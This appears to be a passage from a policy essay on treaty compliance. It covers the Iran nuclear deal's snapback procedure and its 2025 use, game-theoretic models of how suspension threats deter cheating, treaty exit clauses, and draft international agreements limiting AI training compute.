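4. A complainant that was still dissatisfied, and that deemed the matter "significant non-performance", could cease performing its own commitments in whole or in part, notify the Security Council, or do both.

These stages add up to 35 days, although the participants could extend the first two by consensus. The deal did not define "significant non-performance", so the complainant decided what it meant. The response did not have to match the breach, so a participant could have dropped the whole deal because of a violation of one part. Each government acted on its own judgment, as under the general law of treaties, but under the deal's procedure the other governments would have heard the complaint first.

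Under paragraph 37, the Security Council had 30 days after being notified to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions returned, but they did not apply retroactively to contracts already signed. The whole process could take as little as 65 days, whereas the Vienna Convention's procedure can take about two years if the accused state objects.

### Turning the veto around

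The Security Council normally imposes sanctions only if nine of its fifteen members vote for them and none of the five permanent members votes against. Russia or China could therefore have vetoed sanctions on Iran for breaking the deal. The negotiators avoided this by having the Council vote instead on whether to continue sanctions relief.

If France complained and the other fourteen members wanted to keep the sanctions lifted, France, as a permanent member, could veto the resolution to keep them lifted, and the sanctions would return. They would also return if the Council did nothing. Resolution 2231 required the Council's president to submit a draft if no member had done so within ten days, so nobody could stop the process by refusing to propose one. The Council could still have decided otherwise, but any permanent member could have vetoed that decision too.

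This arrangement was defensible because Iran could restart its centrifuges quickly, whereas the Council had taken years to build up its sanctions and might never have agreed to restore them without an automatic rule. Iran could object that a false complaint would restore the sanctions just as a true one would. If the others breached the deal, Iran's own remedy was to resume nuclear work, which risked bringing the sanctions back.

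Unless someone restored the sanctions first, the rule would also end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. Resolution 2231 would expire that day, and the Council would stop considering the matter.

### The American exit and Iran's five steps

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal and would restore its sanctions. Two months earlier, the head of the IAEA had said that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. The United States did not use the complaints procedure in paragraph 36. The procedure would have been little help because it dealt only with failures to carry out the deal's terms, and Trump mostly objected to the terms themselves. The deal had no withdrawal clause, so the United States had no notice period to observe.

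Iran kept to the limits for another year. It then announced a series of steps, about sixty days apart:

- In May 2019 it said it would stop observing the cap on its enriched uranium, and it exceeded 300 kilograms by July.
- In July it began enriching above 3.67 per cent, to about 4.5 per cent.
- In September it dropped the limits on centrifuge research.
- In November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant where the deal allowed none.
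- In January 2020 it said it no longer accepted any limit on its number of centrifuges.

Iran called each step reversible and said it would return to full compliance if it received the economic benefits it had been promised. It continued to admit inspectors. It cited paragraphs 26 and 36 as its legal basis. Paragraph 26 fitted the situation closely because the United States had restored the sanctions it had agreed to lift. European governments replied that they had kept their own promises and that Iran should continue to observe its limits. But paragraph 26 did not require Iran to keep meeting its commitments to the participants that stayed in the deal.

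Iran reduced its compliance in small, announced steps, which gave the other side repeated chances to respond before the deal collapsed. But the pressure fell mainly on European governments, which could not make their banks and companies trade with Iran when those firms feared losing access to the American market. The United States could have solved the problem but wanted a different deal.

On 14 January 2020, nine days after the fifth step, Britain, France and Germany made a formal complaint. According to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, the first stage, meant to last 15 days, was extended on 23 January and then, on 4 February, indefinitely. The three governments wanted to save the deal, and pressing the complaint to the end would probably have destroyed it. Iran, meanwhile, went much further, enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April.

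### From twelve months to ten days

The last part of enrichment takes far less work than the first. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If a plant turns an amount $F$ of feed into $P$ of product and $T$ of waste, the work is

$$S = P\,V(x_P) + T\,V(x_T) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

where each $x$ is the share of uranium-235. By the IAEA's yardstick, a bomb takes roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent. If the waste contains 0.3 per cent, making that much from natural uranium takes about 5,360 units of work. Starting from 3.67 per cent takes about 1,920 units, and starting from 60 per cent takes only about 126.

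An IR-1 centrifuge does roughly 0.9 units of work a year, so the 5,060 that the deal allowed could do about 4,550. The table shows how long those same machines would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from Iran's stock at three dates:

| | Enriched uranium | Highest level | Time for one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, at the deal's limits | about 203 kg (300 kg of gas) | 3.67% | about 12 months |
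| February 2020 | about 1,020 kg | 4.5% | about 4½ months |
| June 2025 | 440.9 kg near 60%, plus larger stocks at lower levels | 60% | about 10 days |

The first figure matches the Obama administration's claim that the deal kept Iran's breakout time to at least a year. By 2025 Iran had many more centrifuges, including much faster ones, so it could have finished sooner than the times in the table. Its June 2025 stock of uranium enriched to near 60 per cent was enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. These times cover only the uranium. Iran would have needed longer to build a usable weapon, and it denies wanting one.

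The 30-day process for restoring sanctions seemed fast in 2015, when Iran would have needed a year to make enough uranium for a bomb. By 2025, Iran could have done so in less than 30 days.

### Knowledge that Iran could not give back

Most of the material changes were reversible, as Iran said. It could have diluted its uranium or shipped it abroad, and put its extra centrifuges back into storage under seal. But its engineers would still have kept the knowledge they gained during the breach.

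The deal was meant to slow this learning. It barred Iran from working on uranium metal, a material used in bomb cores, for fifteen years. It also limited the advanced IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges to small tests for eight and a half years, after which Iran could test up to 30 of them. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium in whole groups of IR-6 machines and had made a small amount of uranium metal. Even if it had then returned to every numerical limit, it would still have known how to build up faster than before. A restored deal would therefore have needed lower limits than the original to give the same breakout time.

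How much harm this did depends on what would have happened otherwise. The deal let Iran do some research on advanced centrifuges, and the limit on the number of IR-1 centrifuges would have expired in January 2026. Iran would have gained some of the same knowledge lawfully, but later.

Inspectors also lost knowledge of Iran's centrifuge production. The IAEA was to monitor Iran's production of centrifuge rotors for twenty years so that it could account for each one, but Iran cut back this monitoring from 2021. Restoring the inspectors' full access would not have let them see the production they had missed, and a secret enrichment plant might have used rotors that nobody had counted. France told the Security Council in 2025 that the agency had lost its continuity of knowledge about large parts of the programme, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that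 Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

### Iran suspends inspections after the strikes

The deal was voluntary, but Iran also has a legally binding safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with that agreement, because it had failed for years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June.

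The inspectors stopped work when the attacks began and left at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. These dates come from the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, as published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. In the same report, the agency takes the legal view that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) gives Iran's reasons as safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

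Iran's ambassador to the agency later said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Damage can explain the lack of access to collapsed tunnels, but it doesn't explain why Iran has not sent a written account of its uranium. Iran's better argument is that its attackers might use such an account to decide where to strike next. The United States answers that inspectors worked in Ukraine throughout a worse war. That comparison is imperfect because Iran's nuclear sites were themselves the targets.

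Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan shows how much the agency may be missing. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that they still do not know exactly where it is.

### Europe restores the sanctions

On 28 August 2025, with Resolution 2231 about to expire, Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day countdown, according to The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025). They offered to extend the resolution if Iran cooperated with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its uranium stock and returned to negotiations, including talks with the United States. The deal had never required such talks.

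On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume. Russia called this serious progress. France replied that Iran had neither resumed cooperation nor disclosed where its uranium enriched to 60 per cent was, which it called "a minimal demand".

On 19 September the Council voted on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, which South Korea had submitted as the Council's president (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). Four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained. The draft needed nine votes to pass, so it would have failed even without the permanent members' vetoes. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the resolution by six months failed by the same margin. On the evening of 27 September, New York time, the old sanctions returned, including an arms embargo and a ban on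 trade in missile technology.

Iran, Russia and China did not accept this. Iran's foreign minister called the restored sanctions "null and void". Russia's representative, using the common name for the procedure, said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Both quotations are from the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

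One could object that the Europeans never finished the stages of the deal's dispute procedure that they had begun in 2020. Paragraph 37 of the deal called for the complaining participant to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust those stages. Britain answered that Resolution 2231 required only a notification from a participant that believed there was significant non-performance. The wording supports Britain, since the resolution "encourages" participants to use the deal's own procedures but does not require it. The problem arose because the negotiators had described the same trigger differently in the deal and the resolution.

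Russia also argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use the procedure by violating the deal themselves. In the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, Russia groups them with the United States, which had tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. The Americans argued then that Resolution 2231 listed the United States by name as a participant, and that nothing since had changed the list. Nearly all the other Council members, including Britain and France, replied that a state that had left was no longer a participant. The Council's president declined to act, and most governments treated the sanctions as still lifted.

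The Europeans had a much stronger claim than the United States because they had never left the deal. Still, Iran could point to October 2023, when the European Union was due to end more sanctions but kept them, citing Iran's breaches. Whether this was a breach or a permitted response depends on the same unfinished complaint. Russia's principle has some support in law, because the International Court of Justice held Hungary's earlier breach against it in the Danube case, but it is doubtful that the principle applies here.

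### Sanctions and inspections in late 2026

Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they could obstruct enforcement. The Council committee that oversees the sanctions had still not met a year after it was re-established, and its members could not agree on a chair, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the panel of experts meant to investigate violations, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Britain pointed out that the sanctions stayed in force, but a state that ignores them now has less to fear from UN investigators.

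The inspections have not recovered either. In November 2025 the IAEA's board demanded a report on the uranium "without delay", according to Radio Farda, the American-funded Persian broadcaster. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. American and Israeli attacks resumed on 28 February 2026, and a June memorandum between Iran and the United States soon broke down. In September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, called this "an exercise in futility" because of the Russian and Chinese vetoes, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

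*UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that by mid-November inspectors had recently visited only the Bushehr power station. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that the agency had been unable to track Iran's enriched uranium for about 18 months, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. The agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon, but its lack of information is not evidence of diversion. Grossi said in October that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to rebuild the damaged plants.

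### What the procedure achieved

Three governments used the reversed vote as its designers intended, restoring six Security Council resolutions on Iran and their sanctions within 30 days despite opposition from two permanent members. Under the Council's ordinary rules, the three governments would almost certainly have failed.

The procedure was much less useful against the United States. A participant that no longer wanted the deal could leave without penalty, and Iran could respond only by withholding its own compliance from all the other participants. Iran's steps then gave the Europeans, who had not caused the original problem, a valid grievance of their own.

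The deal also gave the Europeans a final remedy, restoring UN sanctions, which was so severe that they waited more than five years to use it. They could have stopped performing some of their own commitments earlier, as they eventually did in 2023, but they could only restore the UN sanctions in full. By the time they did, Iran had the 60 per cent uranium and the advanced centrifuges, and the inspectors had already left. The power to restore sanctions was also about to expire, so the Europeans had to use it within weeks of a war or lose it. A later expiry date might have given the Cairo agreement time to work, though Iran might not have signed the deal in 2015 without a firm end to the threat of sanctions.

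Nobody had the authority to decide whether the European notification was valid. As of late 2026, Britain therefore considers every state bound by the arms embargo on Iran, while Russia and China maintain that it ended permanently in October 2025.

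## How a threat to suspend affects compliance

Iran publicly announced the steps by which it stopped observing the nuclear deal, yet European governments waited more than five years before restoring UN sanctions. Decades earlier, in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, the American strategist Fred Iklé (1960) had argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. Governments were then arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought they were neglecting what would happen after a violation was detected. He raised this problem in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961.

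### Why a detected violation may go unanswered

*Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts 2001) recounts Iklé's reasons, which were mostly political. The injured government may value other plans more than punishing a past violation. Foreign opinion may turn against the violator, but not for long. The violator can exploit the weaknesses of international organisations to delay a response. The injured government also needs evidence that its own public will accept as authoritative and impartial, because it will be asking that public to pay for the response.

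Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response to a violation. Restorative measures bring back the situation that would have existed without the treaty, and punitive measures go further. Suspending a treaty is by itself a restorative measure. A state that expects only restoration may reason, in Iklé's phrase, "heads you lose, tails we're even". It gains if nobody notices the cheating, and otherwise it is no worse off than if it had never signed. Iklé argued that to deter such a state, its partners had to show that they would make a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and risking a sharper arms race.

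Governments have sometimes failed to respond to violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, cite the historian Robert Kaufman's finding that the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, and that domestic politics inhibited its response to those it knew about or suspected.

A further difficulty with a treaty that has many members is that a violation may threaten only a few of them. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian states little interest in restoring Iraq's. He adds that some governments must find it easier to dispute American evidence than to join in penalties. They had some grounds for doubt, since the Reagan administration had failed to persuade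 many allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia.

### How much a threat has to cost

Game theorists model threats of this kind as a repeated game between two states. In each round, which might be a year, each state either complies or cheats. Suppose a state gets a payoff of $T=5$ if it cheats alone, $R=3$ if both comply, $P=1$ if both cheat, and 0 if it complies while the other cheats. In a single round a state does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so only the prospect of lower payoffs in later rounds can make it comply.

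A state's discount factor, $d$, is the value it places today on one unit of payoff in the next round, so a higher $d$ means it cares more about the future. An interest rate of 5 per cent gives a $d$ of about 0.95. A government that expects to lose office soon, or expects the treaty to collapse anyway, has a lower $d$. At the same interest rate, a government that sees a 30 per cent chance each year that the treaty will end for unrelated reasons has a $d$ of about 0.67.

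Now suppose that each state threatens to suspend the treaty permanently if the other cheats, and that the response begins $L$ rounds after the cheating starts. A state that always complies gets $R$ in every round, which is worth $R/(1-d)$ in total. A cheat gets $T$ for $L$ rounds and $P$ in every round after that:

$$\frac{T(1-d^L)+P\,d^L}{1-d}$$

The threat deters cheating if complying is worth at least as much. Multiplying both sides by $1-d$ and rearranging gives

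$$R \ge T-(T-P)\,d^L \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^L \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With these payoffs the right-hand side is $2/4$, or 0.5. If the response begins after one round, the threat deters any state with a $d$ of at least 0.5. If it begins after two rounds, $d$ must be at least $\sqrt{0.5}$, about 0.71, so the government with a $d$ of 0.67 would now cheat. Suspending inspections slows detection, so it can weaken the threat that protects a treaty's numerical limits.

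A temporary suspension is a weaker threat. If the response comes after one round and lasts one round, the cheat gains $T-R=2$ at once and loses $R-P=2$ a round later. The later loss is worth only $2d$, so a one-round suspension cannot deter any state with a $d$ below 1. A two-round suspension deters if $2d+2d^2\ge 2$, which requires a $d$ of about 0.62. The same method gives the lowest $d$ at which longer suspensions work:

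| Length of suspension | Response after one round | Response after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One round | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| Two rounds | 0.62 | Cannot deter |
| Three rounds | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Four rounds | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Permanent | 0.50 | 0.71 |

With these payoffs, a suspension deters cheating only if it lasts longer than the cheating did. A state that cheats undetected for five years and then faces a five-year suspension still benefits overall, because its gains came before its losses.

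These figures assume that suspension releases both states, so each gets 1. Under a countermeasure, by contrast, the wrongdoer in principle remains bound. If the violator complied again for one round while its victim withheld performance, the violator would get 0, a loss of 3, and even a one-round response would deter a state with a $d$ of at least 0.67. But the violator would have to accept that one-sided compliance, and Russia never did so under the conventional forces treaty or New START.

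The model also helps explain the hesitation that Iklé described. A suspension lowers the victim's payoff by 2 a round as well, so once the cheating has stopped, both states would do better if the victim forgave it and they went back to complying. A potential violator that foresees this won't take the threat of permanent suspension very seriously.

Deeper limits need stronger threats, because a state usually gains more by breaking them. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. With a discount factor of 0.95, a punishment of two periods is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut in tariffs. Even a permanent punishment can sustain a cut of at most about 37 per cent.

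In their model, the violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the violation, regardless of the victim's loss. The law of countermeasures instead requires a response to be proportionate to the injury. If a violation benefits a state greatly but does its partner only modest harm, a lawful countermeasure may be too small to deter it.

### What a false alarm does

So far the model has assumed that cheating is always detected and that nobody is wrongly accused. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of parties cheat, and that checks catch 90 per cent of the cheats but also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the parties that comply. Out of 1,000 parties, 50 cheat and the checks flag 45 of them. The other 950 comply, and the checks flag about 47.5 of those. The probability that a flagged party has cheated is therefore

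$$\frac{45}{45+47.5}\approx 0.49$$

A rule that suspended the treaty automatically after every flag would punish innocent parties slightly more often than guilty ones, even though the checks sound quite accurate. Better deterrence would increase the share of flags that fall on innocent parties, because fewer parties would cheat. If only 1 per cent of parties cheat, the same checks flag 9 cheats and 49.5 innocent parties, so only about 15 per cent of flags are correct.

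A second check helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first check's. The probability that a party flagged by both checks has cheated is about 94 per cent. But requiring both to flag a party misses 19 per cent of cheats instead of 10, and waiting for the second check may delay the response by a round, which raises the $d$ required for permanent suspension from 0.5 to 0.71. The errors also may not be independent. In the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests, repeating the seismic measurement would have repeated the same bias.

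False alarms also change which punishment is best. Suppose two states both comply, but in every round the checks wrongly flag each of them with a probability of 5 per cent. The chance that a round passes without a false alarm is $0.95^2$, about 0.90. If any flag ends the treaty permanently, the treaty is more likely than not to have ended after seven rounds.

For two states with a $d$ of 0.95, permanent suspension after any flag gives each an average payoff of about 1.7 a round, weighting later rounds less, which is not much better than the 1 they would get with no treaty. Suspending for two rounds after each flag gives them about 2.7. With these numbers, two rounds are still enough to deter cheating, because cheating is much more likely than compliance to raise a flag, but one round is too few. When evidence is doubtful, states therefore do better with the shortest suspension that still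 makes cheating unprofitable, followed by an automatic return to compliance.

George Downs and David Rocke gave another reason for limited punishments in earlier work on trade, which Downs and colleagues summarise. Their reason was uncertainty about domestic politics rather than doubtful evidence. Governments know that an industry may some day demand protection so strongly that breaking a trade agreement will be worth the penalty, but they don't know when. They therefore choose penalties high enough to prevent constant violations but low enough to allow occasional ones. A defence ministry might want similar flexibility for an emergency, though a brief violation of an arms limit could do more harm than a temporary tariff.

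### Enforcement or management

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes doubted that states comply mainly because of threats. According to Downs and colleagues, the two held that states generally keep their agreements, and that the usual causes of violations are an ambiguous text, a government's lack of capacity, or social and economic changes outside its control. In this view, punishment makes little sense in such cases, is expensive, and may start a cycle of retaliation that does more damage than the original violation. Chayes and Chayes preferred that the parties solve non-compliance together, through better dispute procedures, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They argued that a high chance of discovery can itself deter a deliberate violator, because it reduces the expected benefit of cheating.

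Some disputes over arms limits fit this view, such as those that ended in the Flank Document and in joint measurements of nuclear tests. If the United States had stopped observing the 150-kiloton limit because of its early estimates of Soviet test yields, it would probably have punished a state that was complying.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is usually good but deny that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They compare governments to school orchestras that have had to give up most of their rehearsals and may make as few mistakes as before, but only because they now play easier pieces. Governments likewise tend to sign treaties they expect to keep, and many treaties require little that their members would not have done anyway. SALT II, for instance, allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40 per cent between its signing and 1985. Good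 compliance with such a treaty is weak evidence of what would happen under a demanding one.

They also dispute the claim that violations are mostly accidental. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, an aircraft carrier converted from a battle cruiser could weigh at most 33,000 tons, but two American carriers weighed closer to 36,000. Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their announced sizes by 20 per cent. An unclear text or a lack of capacity to comply can hardly explain ships that large.

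Chayes and Chayes's most useful example concerns oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged many times the legal amount. Governments then required separate ballast tanks instead, which inspectors could check in port, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes could credit this to transparency, since a missing tank is much easier to see than a discharge at sea. But a port could also turn away or detain a tanker without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The change made violations both easier to detect and more expensive, so the case doesn't show which mattered more.

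Downs and colleagues have more trouble showing that enforcement works in arms control. The intermediate-range missile treaty, the conventional forces treaty and START all required deep cuts but had no provisions for punishing violations. They reply that the collapse of Soviet power had changed what Moscow would have done anyway, so the treaties may have changed its behavior less than the cuts suggest. That may be true, but nobody can observe what Moscow would have done without the treaties. Downs and colleagues also concede that strongly enforced agreements are rare, which leaves few cases for comparison.

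A government often cannot tell at first whether an apparent violation is deliberate or a misunderstanding. Starting with technical talks is then sensible, particularly if only about half of such suspicions are correct. But a deliberate violator will welcome the delay, so the government should set a deadline for the talks that is shorter than the violator's breakout time.

### Exit clauses and notice periods

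Governments negotiating a treaty usually provide for withdrawal, but much less often for temporary suspension. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 70 per cent of the agreements in her sample had withdrawal provisions, while 19 per cent had escape clauses, which let a party stop performing certain duties for a time under stated conditions. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal provision, escape clause or limited duration. The sample covered economics, the environment, human rights and security.

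*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that a four-month notice period falls at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*. New START's three-month period was therefore short compared with that sample.

A long notice period should discourage a state from leaving suddenly to take advantage of partners that are still complying. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) cites Koremenos and Nau for this idea, and adds that a right to leave reassures a state that it won't be trapped if others quit. In the repeated game, notice lets the other side prepare its response before the leaving state stops complying. If a partner needs six months to respond and the treaty requires nine months' notice, the leaving state never earns $T$. But a notice period doesn't protect against secret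 cheating, or against a state that suspends on the day it gives notice, as the United States did in 2019.

Treaty design seems to follow this logic to some extent. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, reports Koremenos's finding that treaties are more likely to have longer notice periods when they face enforcement problems, meaning that each party could gain by cheating on the others. This is evidence of what negotiators believe about notice periods, but it doesn't show that longer periods improve compliance, since negotiators choose them for the treaties that are hardest to enforce.

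### Where the model breaks down

The two states in the model are identical, unlike real treaty partners. Suppose one of them dislikes the treaty and gets only 1.5 a round from mutual compliance instead of 3. Even if the response comes after one round, the threat of permanent suspension deters that state only if its $d$ is at least $3.5/4$, or about 0.88. No value of $d$ is high enough if the state would rather have no treaty, which was probably close to Russia's attitude to the ban on intermediate-range missiles.

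The model also assumes that there is always another round. In the last months before New START expired, a threatened suspension could have done the other side very little harm. By the model's logic, two states that both know which round is the last should cheat in it. Because they expect this, they should also cheat in the round before, and so on back to the first. Governments don't seem to reason this way, since Russia and the United States apparently stayed at or near New START's limits until the end. They may have expected to negotiate again, or seen little military value in a late build-up.

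Another assumption is that the victim can always reduce the cheat's payoff to 1. If a single violation gave the cheat an advantage that its partner could never reverse, the cheat might keep getting 5 in every later round, and the threat of suspension would not deter it at any value of $d$. One secret missile is unlikely to create such an advantage, but one prohibited AI training run might. In that case, the other parties would have to stop the run before it finished.

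## What draft agreements to limit AI training say about breach and exit

As of late 2026, no agreement gives one government the right to stop another's training run. The United States and China, where companies train most of the leading models, have agreed only to hold a dialogue and to set up a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the new bilateral dialogue would meet by November.

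*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers who draft treaties use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people. Neither government has promised to prevent AI of that kind.

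On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also spoke of keeping human judgment in control of the technology. In a similar understanding in November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in conversation that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government put this into a treaty.

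None of these steps limits training. A binding limit seems far off, because Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead. For now, only researchers' drafts address breach and exit.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

The most detailed draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. MIRI's leaders believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would begin with the United States and China, and other states would join later.

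The paper acknowledges that governments are not ready for this and sketches stages leading up to it. The incident channel announced in September resembles one item in the second stage, secure communication between senior officials. Other items in that stage, such as advance notice of major training runs, have no counterpart in the September announcements.

The draft's main limits are:

- Anyone may carry out a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without permission.
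- Before a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve the run in writing.
- Nobody may carry out a run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which means further training of a model that already exists.
- Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s must stand in a declared and monitored facility. Governments have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and must update the register every 90 days.

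The lower limits act much like the sublimits in older treaties. A company that uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP to improve an old model breaks the post-training limit, even though it is far below the overall ban of 10²⁴. It could lawfully have used the same computation to train a new model if the inspectors had agreed. The rule on chip clusters resembles the flank limits in the treaty on conventional forces because it restricts where a party may keep its chips without limiting the total number.

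These lower limits would also help a state that wants to act early. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice held that Hungary could not terminate a treaty over preparations that were not yet a breach. Under the MIRI draft, assembling 1,000 chips in an undeclared building is itself a violation, so an accuser would not have to wait for a banned training run.

The agreement limits post-training because it could not remove the models people already have. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many developers have released theirs for anyone to download. Governments could not realistically stop people from using these models, but they could try to stop large improvements to them.

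### How the ban compares with current models

The ban's limit is well below the computation used to train current frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft estimates that about 30 models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4. To train any of those 30 legally, a developer would have to cut the computation by more than 90 per cent.

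The authors chose a low limit partly because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today:

$$3^3 \times 10^{24} = 2.7 \times 10^{25}$$

If training became more efficient, a fixed ceiling would allow models considerably better than GPT-4. The draft therefore restricts research that would make training more efficient, and it lets a new technical agency lower the thresholds. In an emergency, the head of the agency could lower them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

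Finke doubts that a limit on computation can stop progress, because better data and methods would keep improving models even under the limit. Scher and colleagues would partly agree, which is why they also want to restrict research. But a government can check how much computation was used much more easily than it can judge whether a research idea is too dangerous to pursue.

The table below uses the paper's calculations of how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the thresholds. The calculations assume that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is possible with low-precision arithmetic. The last column gives the paper's estimate of when domestic authorities would have registered clusters of each size.

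| Number of H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

Below the largest size, authorities would register a cluster at about the time it could finish a banned run. This schedule conflicts with the draft's requirement that each government find every covered cluster within 120 days, because the smallest ones are expected to take until the second year. A government that searched honestly could therefore be in breach on day 121. An accuser could cite the missed deadline as evidence of cheating, and the accused government would have trouble proving that it simply hadn't finished looking.

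### Finding the chips

Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. Sales records would help, since few companies make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. The draft would have inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and would halt production where they could not.

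Older chips are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. The range is wide because little is known about these chips. Even if China declared every chip its officials could find, American analysts might still suspect it of hiding some. American officials faced a similar problem with Russian warheads after New START's declarations stopped.

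National technical means would work well for finding large sites. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts, and satellites can see the power lines and waste heat. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, too little to detect from space. The authors think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. As in New START, each party would promise not to interfere with the others' satellites or hide its activities from them.

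For small sites, the coalition would depend much more on people reporting violations. The draft protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including officials and suppliers, and cancels any contract that would forbid them to speak. Other parties must offer them asylum. A government that punishes a whistleblower also violates the agreement.

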